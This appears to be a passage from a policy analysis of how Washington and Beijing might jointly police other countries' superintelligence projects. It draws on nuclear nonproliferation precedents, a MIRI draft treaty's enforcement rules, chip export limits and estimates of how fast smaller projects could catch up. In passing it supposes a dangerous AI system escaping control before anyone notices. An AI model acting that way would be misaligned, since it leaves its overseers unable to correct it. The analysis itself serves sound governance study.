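The war of 2026 made it harder to return to joint pressure, because Washington had attacked Iran rather than wait for the Council. In September, Washington and Beijing still agreed that Iran should honour its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. They seem to share the aim but disagree about who may enforce it and how.

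### Israel

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although few governments doubt it. The UN Security Council came closest to acting in June 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. In Resolution 487 it unanimously condemned the raid and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Israel did not comply, and the Council never imposed sanctions.

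Washington pressed Israel over its nuclear programme during the 1960s and by 1969 had settled for an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. In a review of research on this policy, Julia Macdonald suspects that Washington would have gone further if Israel had been a less valuable partner, for example by refusing to sell it F-4 fighter aircraft until it joined the treaty. China has called for Israel to join the treaty, but it has never had to decide what it would give up to make that happen, because everyone expects an American veto.

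### Did great powers collude to limit nuclear weapons?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), give the most hopeful account of how rivals can police other countries together. They argue that most countries would rather give up nuclear weapons if their neighbours do the same, so they join the Nonproliferation Treaty willingly. A few want the bomb regardless, and somebody has to coerce them. Coercion is a heavy burden, and a rival may exploit a superpower that carries it alone. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore colluded, sharing the burden and each accepting limits on its own side. This was feasible only because so few countries needed coercing.

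On this account, the superpowers learned from experience that even an ally's nuclear weapons were bad for them. France built nuclear weapons and then left NATO's military command. China built them after breaking with Moscow. Kroenig found that power projection explains opposition to nuclear programmes better than friendship does, which also supports this account. Coe and Vaynman tested a game-theoretic model against archival evidence and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke it. The evidence supported their predictions, and they concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

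Washington and Moscow cooperated in 1977 to stop a South African nuclear test. That August, Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and joint pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test, although it later built a small nuclear arsenal.

Historians disagree about what drove the collusion. Leopoldo Nuti, in the review forum introduced by Maddux, doubts that trouble with France and China was decisive. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to strategic parity, the point at which each superpower could devastate the other. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing might collude over AI only once both felt equally vulnerable, however much trouble their partners caused.

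A competing explanation is American dominance. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in a 2022 book that the United States built up the treaty and got other countries to join through diplomacy, rewards and threats. The reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) largely accept that America was central, though one thinks Gibbons underestimates its reliance on coercion and another points to the role of other states. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland go further in *A subtle call to greatness*, finding that superpower rivalry gave countries outside the treaty opportunities to escape pressure, and that efforts against nuclear spread became much stronger after the Soviet collapse.

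If collusion between the superpowers held back the spread of nuclear weapons, two rivals can police third countries' AI projects together. If American dominance did it, joint policing will be difficult in a world with two AI superpowers, because any country targeted by one can seek the other's protection. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American nonproliferation policy is already becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* also argues that rivalry is eroding the nonproliferation system, but it concludes that the United States, China and Russia should revive their cooperation.

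### How well the argument fits China

Coe and Vaynman were explaining American and Soviet behaviour, and Macdonald asks in her review whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. The evidence from the five cases is mixed. North Korea fits the pattern of collusion best, since China helped to punish an ally for years. Iran fits fairly well until 2018, and Israel does not fit at all. The United States and China colluded in their statements about India and Pakistan, but then each favoured its own partner, which is the kind of exploitation that collusion is meant to prevent.

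The joint sanctions also targeted North Korea and Iran, both adversaries of the United States with close ties to China. The Council has never imposed China-backed nuclear sanctions on an American partner, so a Chinese official could reasonably see this history as a series of Chinese concessions.

But UN votes don't show what patrons do in private. In the 1970s and again in 1988, Washington forced Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. In the second case, a CIA source at Taiwan's nuclear institute had fled to the United States, and American pressure closed the research reactor. Few things could have mattered more to Beijing than stopping this work. Washington did it without a joint list, and would have found it almost impossible to name Taiwan in a public agreement with China.

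Taiwan's case suggests that the two powers could also police AI by each quietly restraining its own partners and expecting the other to do the same. Patrons have the contacts, supplies and security guarantees that make pressure work, and a partner can give in without public humiliation. But neither power can easily check what the other is doing. Washington had its own reasons to stop Taiwan's nuclear programme, including the fear of a war with China, so it did not need proof that Beijing would restrain its own partners in return.

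### What made agreement possible

The successful cases had several features that an AI agreement could copy. International inspectors found that Iran had broken a promise, so China could vote against Iran without accepting Washington's opinion of the Iranian government. The North Korean tests were even harder to dispute, because instruments around the world recorded the explosions.

Agreement was also easier when the measures were mild. China accepted sanctions that hurt North Korea and Iran but left their governments in power and most of China's own trade intact. But mild measures often failed to stop the nuclear programme. An agreement to deny a country new AI chips would probably be easier to reach than one to close its data centres, but it would leave the country with the chips it already had.

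The threat of an open vote helped persuade China to accept Azhar's listing, and the risk of separate American sanctions outside the Council gave China a reason to prefer joint ones it could influence. A committee of only the United States and China would lack the other members who made Chinese resistance embarrassing in 2019, but it would also be free of Russia, whose veto ended the North Korea panel.

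How long each agreement lasted depends on when one starts and stops counting. Washington and Beijing backed new sanctions on North Korea for 11 years and publicly split after more than 15. They worked largely together on Iran for about 12 years, from 2006 to 2018. Washington supported treating ETIM as a terrorist group for 18 years, at least on the list it changed in 2020. The joint demand on India and Pakistan had lost much of its force after three years. Some proposals for a halt assume an AI agreement that would have to hold for several decades, longer than any of these did.

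### Why AI might be harder or easier

AI develops much faster than these institutions have acted. The Council took over four years to go from the discovery of Natanz to the first sanctions on Iran. A single hold in the 1267 committee can last nine months. France is probably 8 to 15 months behind the American frontier, so a project equally far behind could get close to today's frontier, or pass it, while one government was still considering whether to list it.

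AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. North Korea's first test settled the argument about whether it could build a bomb, and the Security Council acted within a week. A dangerous AI system might give no such signal before it escaped control or its owner used it. Washington and Beijing could tolerate waiting for proof that everyone accepted in North Korea's case, because one crude device did not put either of them at North Korea's mercy. If the danger is a superintelligent system, such proof could come too late to stop it.

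Accident risk is the main reason to hope that AI will be different. In all these cases, the two governments mostly argued about what a hostile group or country might do on purpose, and one side faced more of the danger than the other. Azhar threatened India far more than China, so China could protect him at little risk to itself. It could not shelter a partner's uncontrollable AI at so little risk. These precedents are therefore much better evidence of how the two powers handle hostility and leakage than of what they would do if both feared the same accident.

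The closest nuclear parallel is Washington's fear, after the attacks of September 2001, that somebody might steal a Pakistani weapon. Washington spent about $100 million over several years on equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal, and did not try to make it disarm. A government worried about an accident in a friendly country's AI laboratory might similarly send engineers before agreeing to put the laboratory on a list.

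## What happens to a policing regime without an agreed list

Suppose Washington and Beijing both halt their own work on superintelligence and agree that nobody else may build it, but cannot agree on which projects to stop. Each government could still act against the projects it feared. Other countries would then have reason to seek protection, and both halts would become harder to maintain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is useful for studying these effects because it has detailed rules on using force but no list of targets.

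### When one power acts alone

Article XII of the draft lets any member use force if there is credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be in a country that never joined. These measures, which Scher and colleagues call *protective actions*, include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

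A member that considers an attack unjustified can complain under Article XI. The attacker then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can go to the treaty's executive council, which has to review every protective action anyway. The council can order extra monitoring, call for sanctions, recommend protective actions against an offender or require it to give up AI hardware.

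But the council acts only if both its members, the United States and China, agree. If the United States bombed a data centre, the council could not censure it without American consent, because the voting rule makes no exception for a member judging its own conduct. Each power could also block censure of a friendly country. If Israel joined the treaty and attacked an Iranian laboratory, Washington alone could prevent a finding against Israel.

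| Decision under the draft treaty | Who has to agree | Result if Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both council members | No inspection |
| Attack the site | Only the attacker | The attack can go ahead |
| Condemn the attack | Both council members | No finding |
| Condemn a reprisal for the attack | Both council members | No finding |
| Certify that the danger is over | The treaty's institutions, where either council member can probably block the decision | The attack can probably continue |

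The draft therefore makes it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. If Beijing blocked an inspection, Washington might well treat the refusal as evidence of guilt and attack. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but the deadlines don't help if either power can block the ruling. They also concede that no agreement can stop a country from taking action it thinks its security requires.

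Some attacks would be mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and sabotage what is really a national cloud service. They could also miss a real advance that needed few chips, much as DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. A government that fears missing such an advance has a reason to strike early, on weak evidence. These errors may be more likely with third countries, which American and Chinese agencies probably watch less closely than they watch each other.

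### Whether a patron would hold back

Under the draft treaty, members promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. But only the council could settle whether an attack was measured, and it may be unable to decide. If Washington attacked a laboratory belonging to one of China's partners, Beijing could call the evidence poor or the force excessive, retaliate, and then block any finding against itself. The council might never rule on either the attack or the reprisal.

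Beijing would be more likely to keep its promise not to retaliate if it feared the project too. In the invented example of a Chinese partner's project, Beijing's threat score was 1.3 when accident risk was low, well below the threshold of 3. An American attack would then destroy something Beijing valued and barely feared. When accident risk was high, Beijing's score was 4.3, and the same attack would partly serve its interests. The promise is therefore most reliable for projects that the two powers could have agreed to list.

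Secrecy could also make restraint easier. If a cluster of chips kept failing for no obvious reason, the patron could call it an accident and avoid a confrontation. Article XII makes this harder by requiring the attacker to publish a statement as soon as security permits. Scher and colleagues want to prevent abuse by making attackers explain themselves, but a public statement also pressures the patron to respond.

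### Patrons and hidden work

Without a list, a government can't be sure that its project is safe from attack, but it can see that projects backed by a powerful state are safer. Forethought, a research organisation, has published advice for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea on avoiding domination by a United States that has superintelligence. It recommends that they host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models, and stay close enough to China to switch suppliers. If Washington refused them access, they could threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

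The advice is about access to AI, and it discourages these countries from building frontier models themselves. But a government worried about joint policing could use the same methods. Beijing would hesitate to attack a country that hosted American engineers and machines, and Washington would hesitate to attack one that might turn to China. Joint policing would then fall hardest on countries without a patron, whether or not their projects were the most dangerous. Switzerland, whose Apertus model is over the draft treaty's limit, has no military alliance with either power.

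A patron would want something in return. A partner could offer, for example, a place for work that the patron has promised not to do at home. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks and military aircraft, so Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty.

The draft AI treaty tries to prevent this through Article VIII, which forbids members from funding, hosting or supervising prohibited research anywhere. Scher and colleagues discuss a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they would hold all three governments responsible. But both council members would again have to agree before a breach could be formally established, and a host country outside the treaty would not be bound by it.

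The people and the model's files would not be hard to move. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, and that the group essential to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. The chips are harder to move, but a partner such as the Emirates may already have enough. Even if neither power moved any work abroad, each could suspect the other of doing so, because American companies plan to run large data centres in the Gulf and Chinese researchers have agreed to work with Russian ones.

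### How fast a smaller project could catch up

A third country would need less compute than the leaders used if training methods kept improving. Suppose the United States and China freeze the frontier, and a third country has 1/27 of the compute that went into the best existing model. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, the project reaches the frozen level after *t* years, where

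t = ln 27 ÷ ln g

If efficiency triples each year, *t* is three years, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If it rises sixfold each year, *t* is about 1.8 years. One twenty-seventh of the compute is still substantial. For Grok 4, it would be very roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which the chips that Washington approved for G42 could perform in about six days.

The table also shows a project with 1/400 of the frontier's compute, roughly the gap between South Korea's Motif 3 and Grok 4.

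| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to catch up with 1/27 of the compute | Years to catch up with 1/400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| 2 times | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 3 times | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 times | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 20 times | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Several published estimates are close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four. In one, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. Another, based on the price of running open models, is 3.2 times a year, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 6.8. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six.

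Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls. It forecasts a drop of about twentyfold over the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. A commenter on the post thought its estimates too high but threefold too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, but warns against trusting the exact figures.

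The calculation assumes that the project's compute stays constant, that its engineers learn about every improvement, and that the improvements help a small project as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the last assumption. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have risen only 20-fold in ten years, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. But the draft treaty's ceiling is a hundred million times higher than 10¹⁶ operations, so a national project would probably miss out on much less of the gain.

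A freeze would also slow efficiency gains. American and Chinese companies do much of the research behind them, and the draft treaty would ban research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI. If efficiency rose by only 50% a year, catching up from 1/27 would take about eight years. But the project could also buy more chips or train on the answers of frontier models that are still in public use. If its compute and efficiency both tripled each year, it would catch up in a year and a half.

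A country that had caught up would still have to develop superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take. Scher and colleagues guess that the next closest country would overtake the two halted powers in a couple of years, which is consistent with the faster rates in the table.

### How the two halts would weaken

Neither government would be likely to wait until the other's partner had caught up. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. To be out of the treaty by the time a project with 1/27 of the compute caught up, a government would have to give notice after two years if efficiency tripled each year, and after about ten months if it rose sixfold a year.

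Open withdrawal would be unattractive, though. Under Article XV, a departing country has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still attack it if it appears to be building superintelligence. A government that had lost faith in the halt would be more tempted to stay in and work secretly, at home or with a partner.

The two governments would also worry about different projects. American officials might focus on a Russian laboratory with Chinese engineers, and Chinese officials on an Indian or Emirati data centre full of American machines. Each government would probably see its own partner's work as harmless and the other partner's work as a way around the halt. Each could then come to believe that it alone was keeping the agreement.

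### Rival coalitions

Cooperation might shrink without either power formally ending it. American and Chinese officials could keep exchanging warnings about criminal hackers and terrorists but not about governments' AI projects. These warnings would be useful, but each power would be left to deal alone with the projects most likely to reach the frontier.

The regime could also split into rival groups, as the monitoring of North Korea did after Russia's veto in March 2024 ended the UN's panel of experts. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the Security Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. The American representative said the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations, while the Russian representative called it a weapon in Western hands. South Korea's representative compared the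 veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's purpose is to help enforce the UN sanctions by publishing information about violations, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2024).

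The new team can be more candid because Russia and China can't edit its reports. But 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) expected neutral governments to ignore the team, since it has no UN mandate and helping it would look like siding with the West. The team's members might also go easy on China to protect their trade with it. Multinational companies seemed more likely to listen to the team, because they can lose access to Western banks if they break sanctions.

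The team's work so far shows that a coalition can find out a lot about violations but do little to stop them. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, who earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after the UN deadline for sending them home. By the team's figures, about 98 per cent of them are in China and Russia, North Korea's two patrons, which did not join the team. Some make military drones in Russian factories. According to a human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), North Korea's banned coal exports have also recovered, through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia.

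The members can still impose their own sanctions. In October 2026 they and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European measures against North Korea's hackers and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

AI monitoring could split in a similar way. An American-led group would probably publish good evidence about Russian and Iranian projects and much less about Emirati or Israeli ones. A Chinese-led group would probably do the opposite. Each could cut off supplies that its own members controlled, but neither could inspect a site if the host country refused.

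### Limiting chips without naming anyone

A common target list may be unnecessary if the great powers can control the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing such processors. Governments could monitor these few companies, deny chips to every country outside the agreement and limit how many the world produces each year. AI chips usually last only a few years, so even a country with a large stock would eventually need more.

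Limiting chip exports is probably the most practical alternative to a list. It would stop a country with no chips and no patron from starting a large project, and nobody would have to call that country dangerous. But somebody would still have to decide how many chips each country got. Washington's licences for the Gulf depended heavily on how much it trusted the buyer, and Beijing would judge the same buyer differently. China also has a growing chip industry, so the two powers would have to limit their exports together, or each could supply its own partners.

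Like a compute ceiling, chip limits would have to keep tightening. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today will need only about 1,000 in two years. Limits on new sales also do not affect chips already in a partner's data centre, the ones a patron would use for relocated work.

### Whether fear of superintelligence is enough

Countries might also hold back out of self-interest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence endangers even the winner, which might start a war, lose control of its system or destroy its own democracy. They call the choice a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

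With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If *p* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* is 1/9. Verification could therefore be enough even if it is far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war may be "enforcement enough", without air strikes on data centres.

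The argument is much stronger for two countries than for many. Suppose ten other countries could each build superintelligence, each decided independently whether to do so, and any one of them building it would make everyone else's restraint useless. A government that valued mutual restraint at 10 would need a one in nine chance that all ten would hold back, so each would have to be about 80 per cent likely to do so. A government that valued it at 3 would need even odds, so each would have to be about 93 per cent likely to hold back.

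Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which self-interest favours building superintelligence over halting. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States cares only about its own survival and considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. The same reasoning could lead Washington to end its halt if it saw a 20 per cent chance that one of China's partners would build a superintelligence.

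They assume that governments are rational and understand the danger, because the case for racing assumes this and they want to criticise it on its own terms. But a third country might sincerely believe that its system was safe. Fear would not restrain it then, and if its patron believed the same thing, self-interest would give the patron little reason to intervene.

### Whether vagueness deters

If a list is published, every country not on it knows it may carry on. Keeping the limits vague might make all of them more careful. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that NATO has never defined exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would not respond. A country planning a large training run might likewise stop well short of anything that could provoke an attack.

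Delaney also gives reasons why the threat of sabotage might fail. A developer could add a few chips at a time so that no single step seemed to justify an attack, and a government might fear escalation too much to carry out its threat. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow American development by at least six months. This estimate assumes that China is trying to stop the United States. A weak country without nuclear weapons should be easier to deter than the United States, but less so if a patron protected it.

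AI Frontiers recommends clear thresholds for action, partly to reduce the risk of false alarms. They matter even more when two powers enforce a halt separately. A Russian pilot near Estonia knows which alliance might respond, but a developer in Abu Dhabi would have to guess what two governments would each tolerate. Hiring American engineers to reassure Washington could alarm Beijing. The developer would probably try to satisfy one government and rely on it for protection from the other.
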